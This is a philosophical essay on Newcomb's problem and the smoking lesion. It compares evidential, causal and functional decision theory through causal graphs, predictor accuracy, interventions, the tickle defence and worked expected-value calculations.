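In this version, the predictor estimates the fraction f of the population who would take one box. If f is above one half, he puts a million in everyone's opaque box, and otherwise he leaves them all empty. To estimate f, he recruits a sample of people, convinces them they face the real problem, and watches what they do. He gives participants a number R between 0.5 and 1 and tells them, truthfully, that f is either R or 1 − R, but not which. Since people may choose differently when told a different R, he repeats the sampling until the fraction who take one box matches one of the two values he told them.

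This predictor is right about all the one-boxers and none of the two-boxers, or the other way round. Yet a typical participant should still have credence R that the prediction matches her act. Suppose that before choosing she thinks the two values of f equally likely. If she is typical, her probability of taking one box is R when f = R, and 1 − R when f = 1 − R. The box is full only when f = R, so by Bayes' theorem

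P(F | one box) = (0.5 × R) / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R.

The corresponding calculation for two-boxing gives a probability of R that the box is empty. Her own choice is a sample of only one from the population, but it is strong evidence because she has just two hypotheses about that population and they are widely separated. EDT therefore values the two acts exactly as it does when the predictor studies her individually.

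The result depends on the even prior. If she were 99 percent sure beforehand that one-boxers are the minority, then with R = 0.9 her probability of a full box given one-boxing would be only 0.083. The same calculation gives the same figure for the gene rate among smokers in the population where one person in a hundred has the gene. The result also depends on her seeing herself as typical. Neal concedes that this may be hard to arrange, because every participant knows which group the prediction is about.

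CDT recommends taking both boxes here for the usual reason, and the impersonal setting makes this easier to accept. Everyone in a given population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so every two-boxer leaves with exactly a thousand dollars more than every one-boxer. The argument from average winnings supports one-boxing only when we pool populations. Suppose 900 people take one box in one group of 1,000, and 100 do in another group of 1,000. Across both groups, one-boxers average 900,000 dollars and two-boxers 101,000, although two-boxers did better in each group. Ahmed and Schwarz disagreed about whether to group players by what they know or by what is in their boxes, and here the two methods produce visibly different groups.

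Neal thinks that a prediction about *you* perhaps invites confusion, and he argues for two-boxing against a realistic predictor who sorts people into categories. As an objection to EDT, the argument from the impersonal problem seems to carry over to the individual one, because the conditional probabilities and payoffs are the same. Anyone who one-boxes in the individual problem because V is higher must also one-box in the impersonal one, where she would be giving up a thousand dollars because her own choice suggests that strangers have chosen the same way. An evidentialist can accept this consistently, but it counts against her view.

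The step is weaker against someone who one-boxes because the prediction depends on how *she* decides. The impersonal predictor's estimate comes from other people and would have been the same had she reasoned differently, whereas an individual predictor may be responding to her reasoning. Neal himself thinks that how the prediction is made can matter, since he recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. For anyone who shares the intuition about the impersonal problem, that problem therefore shows that a high R is not enough to justify one-boxing, but some other feature of the individual problem might still justify it.

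### Whether a choice is an intervention

The calculation with the deleted arrow assumes that choosing an act is a way of intervening on it. For Glymour and Meek, the two camps disagree only about this assumption, since both can use the ordinary formula for expected utility once they have settled whether a decision is an intervention. Hitchcock applies their approach to cases with crystal balls and time travellers. Huber argues that CDT understood in this way is a kind of EDT, because an agent should condition on all her evidence, which often includes the fact that she made the act occur by herself.

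Pearl takes it as common sense that agents should always regard themselves as intervening when they face a real decision. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, argues that he is wrong. Since an intervention has to come from outside the graph and be independent of the act's causes inside it, the agent's choice is an intervention only if the intention she forms by deliberating is an outside cause of this kind. Stern describes three predictors for whom this fails:

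- The predictor is right in every possible case, not just in every case so far. If her intention could vary independently of her earlier disposition, act and prediction would sometimes differ, so it can't.
- The predictor is right 95 percent of the time, and the remaining 5 percent is pure chance with no further cause. Every act then has a 95 percent chance of matching the prediction, and nothing she does can change that.
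- The predictor is right 95 percent of the time and goes wrong only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. Her act may have outside causes, but her intention is not one of them.

In these cases Stern thinks that EDT gives the right advice. With a 95 percent predictor, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000, and the agent cannot take herself out of the population those figures apply to. If the predictor's errors instead came from people's deliberations overriding their earlier dispositions, the agent might be able to intervene, and two-boxing could be right at the same accuracy. So Stern thinks the agent needs to know where the errors come from as well as R.

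Stern draws on an argument from the philosopher Michael Dummett to argue that an agent who cannot intervene still has a decision to make. The agent does not yet know what she will do, but she knows that she will do whatever she decides. By deciding to take one box, she rules out the possibility that she takes two, and that is enough for a decision even if her disposition settled the matter long ago. This seems right as an account of what deliberating is like, but it doesn't yet show that she should treat her act as evidence about what is in the box. A causalist can agree that she is deciding and still tell her to hold the contents fixed.

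Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, also doubts that choices are interventions, but he remains a two-boxer. He points out that a fallible predictor may err only because his evidence is poor. The agent's disposition could fully determine her choice while the predictor sees only imperfect signs of that disposition. Then the act has no outside cause and nobody can intervene on it in the technical sense, yet she still has a choice. He adds that robots also face decisions, though almost nobody thinks they have a free will that escapes causation.

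An outside cause can also be the wrong kind to consider when deciding what to do. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles that sometimes make her take one box regardless of her disposition. These count as interventions because they are independent of the disposition. But she does not control them, and they don't depend on what she believes or wants, so asking what would happen given such a fluctuation is an odd way to work out what she should do.

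### When the agent is unsure whether she intervenes

An agent may not know whether her choice is an intervention. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let q be her credence that it is one, let R be the predictor's accuracy when it is not, and let p be her prior probability that the box is full. Averaging the causal and evidential values gives

one box: q × pM + (1 − q) × RM

both boxes: q × (pM + K) + (1 − q) × [(1 − R)M + K].

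Subtracting the second line from the first removes p, and one-boxing wins when

(1 − q)(2R − 1) × M > K.

With R = 0.9 and the usual amounts, this holds whenever q is below 0.99875, so two-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if she is almost certain that she is intervening. The next table gives the limit for other values of R.

| R | One-boxing wins if q is below |
|---|---|
| 0.501 | 0.5 |
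| 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 0.90 | 0.99875 |
| 0.99 | 0.99898 |

Strength matters again, though the limit on q hardly changes once R is well above one half. The limits are high mostly because M is so much larger than K. If M were only ten times K, the limit at R = 0.9 would be 0.875. In the smoking case, the agent should abstain if (1 − q) times the evidential dependence times L exceeds e. Suppose the pleasure e is 1 and the loss L is 10. In the earlier population where half the people had the gene, the dependence was 0.60, so she should abstain if q is below about 0.83. In the population where one person in a hundred had the gene, the dependence was 0.06, so she should smoke whatever q is.

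The R in this formula is the predictor's accuracy for people who are not intervening, which may be higher than the overall accuracy the agent has heard about. Stern gives an example with 100 subjects, ten of whom have temporarily received libertarian free will without knowing it. The predictor is right 95 percent of the time, and all his errors concern those ten, about whom he can only guess, so R is 1 for the other ninety. An agent with q = 0.1 then finds one-boxing better by 0.9 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 899,000 dollars. EDT gives the same figure if she uses the overall accuracy of 0.95. That accuracy already reflects the chance that she is intervening, so using it as R would discount the evidence twice.

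Stern considers this mixture, which he calls "hybridized decision theory". For a predictor who is right 95 percent of the time about people who do not intervene, he finds that two-boxing is better only if the agent's credence that she is intervening exceeds 899/900, which agrees with the formula. He then rejects the mixture because it treats all failures to intervene alike.

His example is Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. An obsession with Halloween also causes yellowish skin, and it gets children ostracised at school. Moriah is sure that her iron levels do not influence her intention to dye her skin, but she suspects that an obsession might. The mixture gives some weight to the possibility that she is not intervening, and in that part every correlation with yellow skin counts. The risk of fatigue therefore becomes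 a reason against the dye, although she knows that her decision is no evidence about her iron levels.

Stern's own rule adds a node for the agent's intention. The agent lists the causal hypotheses she takes seriously, including different views about which arrows lead into the intention. She conditions on forming the intention within each hypothesis and weights the results by her credence in the hypotheses. Moriah then counts the correlation with being ostracised, to the extent that she thinks an obsession may have caused her plan, and ignores the correlation with fatigue.

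Newcomb's problem has only one common cause. If Moriah's two possibilities become "my disposition influences my intention" and "it does not", and each hypothesis leaves the contents of the box to chance, Stern's rule gives exactly the inequality above. It departs from the mixture only when the act has several causes and the agent's intention is linked to some of them but not others. Stern accepts that in the smoking case, an agent who thinks her genes may partly determine her intention can have a cancer-related reason to abstain, even though smoking is harmless. He knows that almost everyone has the opposite intuition, which he attributes to people assuming by default that they are intervening. On that assumption, smoking is better whether or not they have the gene, so he thinks nothing prompts them to question it.

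### Causal decision theory without interventions

Stern also noticed a difficulty for agents who are certain that they are intervening, and Schwarz gives a numerical example. Suppose an agent is sure that her free decision to smoke is causally and statistically independent of cancer, but does not know the chances. On one hypothesis, the chance that she freely decides to smoke and the chance that she gets cancer are both 0.9. On the other, both are 0.1. She gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5, so her credence in cancer is 0.5. Learning that she has freely decided to smoke raises her credence in the first hypothesis to 0.9, and her credence in cancer to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Because she is uncertain about the chances, her credences still correlate smoking with cancer, even though she conditions on an intervention and knows that the correlation is spurious.

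Neal's impersonal problem works in much the same way. Given the fraction of one-boxers, a participant's act provides no further evidence about what is in her box, so the act is evidence only because she does not know the fraction. Deleting an arrow into her act would not remove this evidence if even free choices are evidence about the population.

The remedy is to weight the causal hypotheses by the agent's credences *before* she takes her act into account, as Lewis's formula and an earlier rule of Stern's both do. In the example, cancer then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whichever act she considers. Stern's earlier rule still used interventions within each hypothesis, but Schwarz argues that they are unnecessary. When the agent chooses in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are no longer a matter of chance. She can therefore treat "the box is full" and "the box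 is empty" as two causal hypotheses with the same graph but different probabilities. Within each, conditioning on the act cannot change the contents, so two-boxing is better by K. This is essentially the decision theory of Lewis and Skyrms, and it requires no premise about whether choices are interventions.

It also makes q irrelevant. Stern's rule made strength matter again because its hypotheses left the contents of the box to chance, so the agent's intention could still be evidence about them. If the hypotheses specify the contents, the rule recommends two-boxing at every q. Huber observes that the recommendations of Lewis's theory, Skyrms's theory and Stern's earlier theory depend on which set of states the agent considers. He proposes a formula based on post-intervention probabilities that avoids this dependence.

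Schwarz's version seems the better defence of two-boxing because it does not require the agent to escape the influence of her own disposition. It does require her to divide the possibilities according to what is in the box and to keep her prior credences in them fixed as she compares her options. The causalist does this because the agent does not control the contents. The graph can represent that fact, but it cannot supply the principle the evidentialist rejects, which is that an agent should ignore what her act indicates about things she does not control.

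## The view that the link from decision procedure to prediction decides

Neal's impersonal problem leaves open whether an agent should take one box when the prediction depends on her own reasoning. On a third view she should, if the dependence is strong enough. Its defenders agree with causalists that an act cannot change an earlier prediction. But the agent's way of deciding may have existed before the prediction, in which case it can be a cause of both the prediction and the act. They therefore give it a node of its own:

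act ← decision procedure → prediction → contents of the opaque box

This fork has the same shape as the one in the first section, but the agent considers alternatives at a different node. A causalist compares different settings of the act, which removes the arrow from the procedure to the act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) traces two-boxing to this step, in which the causalist treats her act as if nothing had caused it because her map of the problem contains no model of her own decision function. On the third view, the agent compares different settings of the procedure, which leaves both arrows out of it in place.

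Let s be the strength of the arrow from procedure to prediction. This is the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing when the agent has a one-boxing procedure, minus the probability that he expects it when she has a two-boxing procedure. A one-boxing procedure is better when s × M > K, which means s > 0.001 with the usual amounts.

If the procedure determines the act, observing the act reveals the procedure, and the first bracket in the product identity equals 1. If the procedure is also the only common cause, the evidential dependence of a full box on one-boxing equals s, and EDT and the third view lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices when some other trait also links the act to the prediction.

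### Spohn's early decision

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, defends one-boxing as a causalist. He had favoured two boxes since 1976, but came to think that if a theory's defenders complain that irrationality is being rewarded, the theory must have a poor account of rationality. He begins with the usual causalist graph, in which the act and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff but neither has an arrow to the other. If an arrow ran from the act to the prediction, he says, nobody would dispute one-boxing. He rules out backward causation, yet he claims that a graph with this arrow can represent the problem correctly.

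Spohn explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers the agent 10,000 dollars if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain-reading machine checks whether she has the intention, and the payment does not depend on whether she drinks. If she leaves the decision until noon, she has no reason to drink, because the machine has already taken its reading. But the scientist asked her to decide before midnight. A decision made before midnight causes both the machine's reading and the drinking, and 10,000 dollars outweighs a few hours of illness. He concludes that she should decide to drink, and at noon should drink without reconsidering.

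He represents this by adding a *decision node* to the graph. Its values are decision situations, which are combinations of beliefs and desires that end in an intention. The node has an arrow only to the act if the agent decides late, but also has one to the machine's verdict if she decides early.

For Newcomb's problem, Spohn contrasts his graph with one from Eells, in which an unknown earlier factor influences both the decision situation and the prediction. In Eells's graph the decision situation does not influence the prediction, and Spohn agrees that the agent should then take both boxes. In Spohn's own graph the decision situation is the common cause of the action and the prediction. If it determines or strongly influences the prediction, the agent does best to decide on one box.

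He draws the same contrast for smoking. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, the agent should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking, she should not smoke or even want to. A survey could find the same difference in cancer rates between smokers and abstainers in both cases, so she could not tell from the evidential dependence alone which case she was in.

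Spohn then has to remove the decision, the common cause of the act and the prediction, from the graph. Removing a common cause normally leaves an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one. Here that arrow would run from the prediction to the act, and a causalist would delete it along with every other arrow into the act. Spohn instead draws this arrow from the act to the prediction, whatever their order in time. He calls it a "shadow arrow", a trace of the removed common cause. He argues that the timing of the prediction makes no difference to the causal structure. If the decision had an effect later than the act, the arrow from the act to that effect would remain, so he thinks an earlier effect should be treated the same way.

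A causalist could treat the two effects alike by deleting both arrows, since neither effect depends on the act once we hold the decision fixed. The shadow arrow therefore seems justified only if the agent is choosing the value of the decision node, and she can influence the prediction in this way only if she decides before it is made. In the usual story, she hears about the boxes after the prediction. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this commitment by deliberating. He compares it to her belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which she may hold without ever having considered it.

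Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The weakness seems serious when the agent is still unsure what to do. If she discovers a commitment to two-boxing instead, she learns that the opaque box is probably empty, but it is too late to change what she was committed to.

### Functional decision theory's two graphs

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents a theory, FDT, that treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes the agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent does not have to decide early. She asks which output of this function would have the best results. If the predictor has modelled her accurately, his model computes the same function, so its output matches hers for the same reason that two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048.

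Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It does not require a common cause, because the calculators would still give the same answer if humans and aliens had built them independently on opposite sides of the universe. It also differs from correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, replacing one with a green one would not change the other's colour.

An imperfect predictor weakens the prediction's dependence on the decision procedure but doesn't remove it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the function node has arrows to both the act and the prediction. Setting the node to one-boxing gives an expected payoff of $990,000, and setting it to two-boxing gives $11,000. EDT gives the same payoffs because the function is the only link between the act and the prediction.

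EDT and CDT can reuse their models of Newcomb's problem for the smoking lesion by changing the labels, but FDT needs a new graph. People with the lesion get cancer with probability 0.99, and people without it with probability 0.01. The lesion also makes people enjoy smoking, so the function receives different preferences as input for people who have it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore draw two function nodes, one for each set of preferences, and the lesion determines which node controls the act. Neither node has an arrow to cancer, because the lesion contains no model of the agent and affects her health in the same way whatever her function returns.

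Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and let the pleasure of smoking be worth 1,000 dollars. Changing the output of the function for people who enjoy smoking from "abstain" to "smoke" does not affect the risk of cancer and adds 1,000 × p dollars of expected value. The gain is multiplied by p because this function controls her act only if she has the lesion, and in this version she cannot tell whether she does. FDT therefore recommends smoking and taking one box, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends in its standard form.

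A causalist can see that the two problems differ without accepting any claim about mathematical functions. Suppose someone offers her a binding commitment to take one box, which takes effect before the prediction, and another to abstain from smoking, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first because it greatly improves her chance of getting a million, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her survival. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problems must differ in some way that matters for decisions.

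To compare possible outputs, an FDT agent must suppose that her function returns something it logically cannot return, a difficulty that CDT does not share. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions, so they assume that the agent already has a graph of the relevant dependences. They describe working out this graph from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. If the strength of the arrow from function to prediction decides the problem, the agent also needs some way to estimate that strength.

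### Mechanised graphs

MacDermott and colleagues represent the same idea in a way that makes the strength easier to estimate. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets its probability table. The mechanism for the act is the agent's *decision rule*. For Newcomb's problem they draw

decision rule → act

decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction

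with further arrows from the act and the prediction to the payoff. The graph no longer needs a separate predisposition node, because the rule explains why act and prediction match. EDT conditions on the act and CDT intervenes on it, as before, whereas FDT intervenes on the rule, so that a change in the rule reaches the payoff through the act and through the prediction.

In the same notation, a graph for the smoking lesion would have arrows from the gene to the cancer and to either the decision rule or the act. The rule could affect the cancer only through the act, and smoking is harmless, so intervening on the rule leaves the risk of cancer unchanged. Conditioning on the rule may change the risk, because if the gene influences which rule people follow, following a rule that recommends smoking is evidence of the gene. Like CDT, FDT ignores the arrows into the node at which it intervenes, but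 it intervenes on the decision rule instead of the act.

MacDermott and colleagues also define a version of CDT that intervenes on the rule in an ordinary physical graph, and it takes one box too. So one-boxing does not require an arrow that represents a logical relation. This version of CDT and FDT disagree when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with identical source code. Physically changing the policy her code produces would not change her opponent's policy, so this version of CDT recommends defecting. FDT treats the change as a change in what the code does wherever it runs, so it recommends cooperating.

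One could estimate the rule's effect in the physical version by randomly assigning decision rules to people and recording what the predictor does. MacDermott and colleagues know of no corresponding experiment for the logical version, even in principle.

The choice between the two versions can also matter in Neal's impersonal problem. Physically changing one participant's procedure does not change the predictor's estimate, which is based on other people, so s is zero for her and she should take both boxes. But if many people in the predictor's sample compute the same function as she does, an FDT agent would treat their choices as depending on that function's output. With enough such people, she could have a reason to take one box.

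### The effect of teaching everyone a decision theory

Sjölander uses the physical version to calculate when CDT does better than EDT. His graph for Newcomb's problem has one node for the agent's decision theory and another for traits such as age, sex and education. Both nodes have arrows to the prediction, and the traits also influence which theory the agent follows. The predictor might detect her theory from its effects on things such as her eye movements, body language or neural activity.

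Sjölander complains that philosophers call one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. He takes the viewpoint of a policymaker who could make everyone follow the same decision theory, perhaps through education. By this standard, the best theory is the one that would give the highest average payoff.

He assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the averages their theory uses, which for EDT are those of the population before the policy. He also assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for the evidential dependence to exceed K/M. Everyone then takes one box under EDT and both boxes under CDT. The payoff is the money. He assumes that two theories lead to the same predictions if they prescribe the same act for everyone. CDT therefore ties with his own "personal decision theory", which also recommends both boxes here.

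The two averages are

CDT: K + [1 − P(predicts both | do(CDT))] × M

EDT: [1 − P(predicts both | do(EDT))] × M.

Write Δ, or delta, for the effect of the theory on the prediction:

Δ = P(predicts both | do(CDT)) − P(predicts both | do(EDT)).

Subtracting the average for EDT from the average for CDT leaves K − Δ × M. CDT therefore does better when

Δ < K/M,

which is 0.001 for the usual amounts. Δ is the strength s for the case where the two procedures are CDT and EDT. If the theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1, and people get a million dollars under EDT and a thousand under CDT. If it has no effect on the prediction, Δ is 0, and CDT is better by a thousand dollars.

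Sjölander uses the same threshold as the evidential calculation, K/M, but compares it with the effect of changing people's decision theory rather than with the whole correlation between act and prediction.

In the smoking lesion, a decision theory can affect the payoff only through the act. Sjölander proves that, in such cases, if agents' beliefs are correct, CDT does at least as well on average as any theory that makes everyone act alike. Smoking is then the better policy if it is harmless and people enjoy it on average, however strong the arrows from the gene are.

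He also considers theories that tell people to choose at random. Suppose everyone takes both boxes with probability t, and let h(t) be the resulting probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. The average payoff is K × t + [1 − h(t)] × M, so a small increase in t raises it if h rises by less than K/M times that increase. If the predictor always expects the more likely act, and a theory makes people take both boxes 49 percent of the time, every opaque box will be full and the average payoff will be 1,000,490 dollars. This is more than people would average under either EDT or CDT, even though Δ is 1.

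### Two predictors with the same accuracy

Two predictors can both have R = 0.9 and very different values of Δ. Suppose the first predictor knows only people's age and education. These traits divide a population of 1,000 into two equal groups, and 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second take one box. He expects everyone in the first group to take one box and everyone in the second to take both, so he is right about 450 of the 500 one-boxers and 450 of the 500 two-boxers. Teaching people a decision theory does not change which group they are in, so half of the opaque boxes are full whichever theory they learn.

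The second predictor reads each person's decision procedure and gets it wrong one time in ten.

| | Reads only age and education | Reads the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| R before the policy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average for one-boxers before the policy | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Average for two-boxers before the policy | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| Boxes full if everyone follows CDT | 50% | 10% |
| Boxes full if everyone follows EDT | 50% | 90% |
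| Δ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average if everyone follows CDT | 501,000 | 101,000 |
| Average if everyone follows EDT | 500,000 | 900,000 |

Before the policy, nobody could distinguish these predictors by the winnings alone. An agent who knows R but not which group she belongs to has the same conditional probabilities in both cases, so EDT recommends taking one box against both predictors. CDT recommends taking two boxes against both. On the third view, she should take two boxes against the first predictor and one against the second.

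A predictor might also read the procedure of a randomly chosen share w of people and use age and education for the rest. Suppose he is still right 90 percent of the time. The evidential dependence of 0.8 then divides into 0.8 × w through the procedure and 0.8 × (1 − w) through the other traits, and only the first part contributes to Δ. CDT does better if 0.8 × w is below 0.001, that is, if he reads the procedure of fewer than one person in 800. If he reads it for one person in 100, EDT does better by 7,000 dollars on average.

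The same limit applies to an agent who doesn't know which of the two predictors she faces. On the third view, she should take one box if she thinks the chance that her predictor reads procedures is greater than 1 in 800.

The value Δ = 0 for the first predictor assumes that he does not study the population again after the policy takes effect. If he did, he would find that both groups take two boxes under CDT, or one box under EDT, and Δ would rise to 1. The policymaker should then teach EDT, although one person who changed only her own procedure would not affect the prediction. Such cases show that the best theory to teach a whole population may not be the best one for a single member to adopt. Sjölander's model leaves them out because it treats agents as independent of one another.

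### The best procedure and the best act

Causalists can accept Sjölander's arithmetic and still take both boxes. A policymaker can use it to decide what to teach people before the prediction, but the agent in front of the boxes chooses after it. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, Joyce agrees with Lewis that the predictor rewards irrationality. The agent may wish she had a one-boxing disposition, but this doesn't make one-boxing the better act now.

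Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the objection with a predictor who rewards people for choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. People would benefit from acquiring this habit before meeting him, but that does not make alphabetical order a good reason for choosing. They reply that this predictor rewards a particular way of choosing, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone whom he expects to take one box, whatever her reasons. They also argue that a correct theory should recommend its own use. A causalist who expected to face Newcomb problems would want to stop following CDT in them, if she could do so before the predictor made his predictions. Joyce accepts this consequence and does not regard it as an objection to CDT.

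The causalist can still appeal to dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this argument changes the act while holding the prediction fixed. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They think dominance reasoning should hold fixed the relation between function and prediction, in which case two-boxing makes the agent worse off. But in using dominance this way, they already assume that the agent should consider alternatives at the function node, which a causalist denies.

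The disagreement is sharpest when both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if he expects the agent to take only that box when she sees the money in it. If she sees the million, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the extra thousand too, because her act is no longer evidence about the contents. FDT recommends leaving the thousand. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that people who would leave the thousand can expect 990,010 dollars, and people who would take it about 11,000.

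Yudkowsky and Soares compare this case with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue her only if she will pay 1,000 dollars once they reach town. When she gets there, paying brings her no further benefit, yet many people think she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think anyone who agrees should also leave the thousand dollars in the transparent box, because the two problems have the same structure. They suggest that people judge them differently because breaking a promise to a rescuer seems immoral. A causalist could reply that paying is right because breaking the promise would be immoral, and that no such reason applies when the agent faces a box of money.

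The averages are good evidence about which disposition is better to have before the prediction. They support taking one box only if choosing an act now also counts as choosing the procedure that the predictor examined. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does, because the agent's present reasoning is an instance of the function that the predictor modelled. Causalists think that the agent can now affect only the act, and therefore that even a Δ of 1 is no reason to take one box.

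## Whether the link survives what the agent knows about herself

In most of the calculations so far, the agent knows the population frequencies but nothing special about herself. A real agent can also tell whether she craves cigarettes, what she believes about the boxes, and which way she is leaning as she deliberates. An evidentialist should condition on all of this as well as the act. So she should consider only the *residual dependence*, the evidential dependence that remains given everything she already knows.

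### The tickle defence

Evidentialists who agree that the agent in the smoking lesion should smoke usually appeal to the *tickle defence*. They suppose that the lesion (the gene of the earlier examples) makes people smoke by making them want to. The agent notices this desire, the "tickle", before she chooses, so the bad news about her health has already arrived. The graph is

cancer ← lesion → desire → smoking

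Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90 percent of people with it and 10 percent of people without it have a strong desire to smoke. Suppose also that 80 percent of people with a strong desire smoke, as do 20 percent of the others. The probability of smoking is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 with the lesion, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 without it. Because half the population has the lesion, 74 percent of smokers have it, compared with 26 percent of abstainers. For someone who knows nothing about her desire, the probability of the lesion is therefore 0.48 higher if she smokes than if she abstains.

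Suppose she notices that her desire is strong, which raises her probability of having the lesion to 0.9. Among people with a strong desire, those with and without the lesion smoke equally often, so the probability stays at 0.9 whether she smokes or abstains. If her desire is weak, the probability is 0.1, and her choice does not change that either. The residual dependence is zero in both cases, so under EDT she should smoke because she enjoys it.

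The tickle defence removes the smoking lesion as a counterexample to EDT, but only by making it a case where EDT and CDT agree. According to Neal, Ahmed accepts this and says that someone who can sense a tickle is not facing a real smoking lesion problem. Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people judge smoking to be right because they reason causally, and that evidentialists came up with the tickle afterwards. That seems likely, since few people ask how well the agent knows her own desires before they answer. But this is an objection to the defence as an account of our intuitions, and EDT could still give the right advice for a different reason.

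The defence depends on accurate self-knowledge. Suppose that, whether her desire is strong or weak, the agent misjudges it one time in ten. When her desire seems strong to her, her probability of having the lesion is 0.88 if she smokes and 0.65 if she abstains. The act still shifts the probability by 0.22, almost half of the original 0.48, because smoking is further evidence that her desire is as strong as it seems.

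### Metatickles and deliberation

An agent might have no distinctive feeling to notice. Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute for it, knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a *metatickle*. According to *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023), Eells assumes that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which the act is best, and that she believes this. Once she knows her beliefs and desires, the act gives her no further evidence about the common cause. Jeffrey's version concerns the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, since those are the ones she acts on.

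If the argument works, it works for Newcomb's problem too, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes. An evidentialist who wants to smoke and also to take one box has to explain why self-knowledge removes the evidence in the smoking lesion but not in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed does this by stipulating that nobody facing Newcomb's problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from the other people who face it.

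Eells and Jeffrey said little about how the agent reaches her final beliefs. Brian Skyrms described the process as a loop. As the agent becomes more inclined to take one box, she grows more confident that the million is there. That changes the expected values of her options, which changes her inclination, and so on until she has nothing more to learn. According to Huttegger, Skyrms showed that this kind of deliberation does not robustly reconcile the two theories, even if we grant Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions. Huttegger drops one of the assumptions and finds plausible models in which the theories come to agree. In these models they conflict only when the agent doubts that her deliberation will fully control what she does.

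Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, grants Eells that deliberation eventually makes the act uninformative, but argues that this may happen too late to keep EDT from ending up with the wrong act. In his example, a man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He believes that the word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, if and only if there is popcorn for sale. He considers himself suggestible and expects to go for popcorn only if the signal influences him. Going is therefore strong evidence that there is popcorn.

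Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −5 if there is none, while staying is worth −1 and 0 respectively. The man's probability that there is popcorn is 0.02, but it would be 0.95 given that he goes. EDT values going at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, and staying at about zero. As he becomes convinced that he will go, he also becomes convinced that there is popcorn, and each recalculation confirms the choice. By the end, going may provide no further evidence, but his deliberation has already convinced him that there is popcorn. CDT uses his initial probability of 0.02, values going at −4.7, and recommends staying.

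In the smoking lesion, a mistaken belief formed this way would do no harm, because smoking is better whether or not the agent has the lesion. Sobel thinks people took the tickle defence seriously only because they concentrated on problems with a dominant act. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) similarly finds that even ideal evidential and causal agents would choose differently in some problems without a dominant act. It adds that they would sometimes hope for different things when someone else is acting. For example, a friend who cannot feel the agent's desire to smoke still learns something about the agent's health from seeing her light a cigarette.

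Jeffrey tried to deal with Newcomb problems by revising EDT. Under his *ratificationism*, the agent should choose an act that would still look best if she supposed that she had finally decided on it. If her decision already reveals everything that smoking would reveal about the lesion, smoking passes this test and abstaining fails. Jeffrey gave up the proposal because of a version of the prisoner's dilemma that he credited to Bas van Fraassen, in which whatever might stop one prisoner from confessing after she had decided to confess would probably stop the other as well. Even given her decision, then, her act is still evidence about what the other prisoner does. Sobel doubts that this is realistic, since a stroke is unlikely to strike both prisoners at once. But the case shows how an act can still provide evidence to an agent who fully knows her own decision, provided that the common cause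 also affects whether she carries it out.

### A lesion that also acts on the choice

The same thing can happen with smoking. Suppose the lesion also weakens people's resistance to cigarettes, or makes them better at finding excuses. Among people with a strong desire to smoke, 90 percent of those with the lesion now do, compared with 60 percent of those without it. The graph then has an extra arrow directly from the lesion to the choice.

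The agent notices her strong desire, so her probability of having the lesion is 0.9 before she chooses. If she smokes, it becomes

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.93,

and if she abstains, it becomes

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.69.

Given what the agent knows about herself, her probability of having the lesion is still about 0.24 higher if she smokes than if she abstains. Using the earlier cancer risks of 0.8 with the lesion and 0.05 without it, her probability of cancer is then about 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.18 higher if she smokes. At the earlier stakes (a pleasure of 1 and a loss of 10), EDT recommends abstaining when this difference exceeds 0.10, so it recommends abstaining here.

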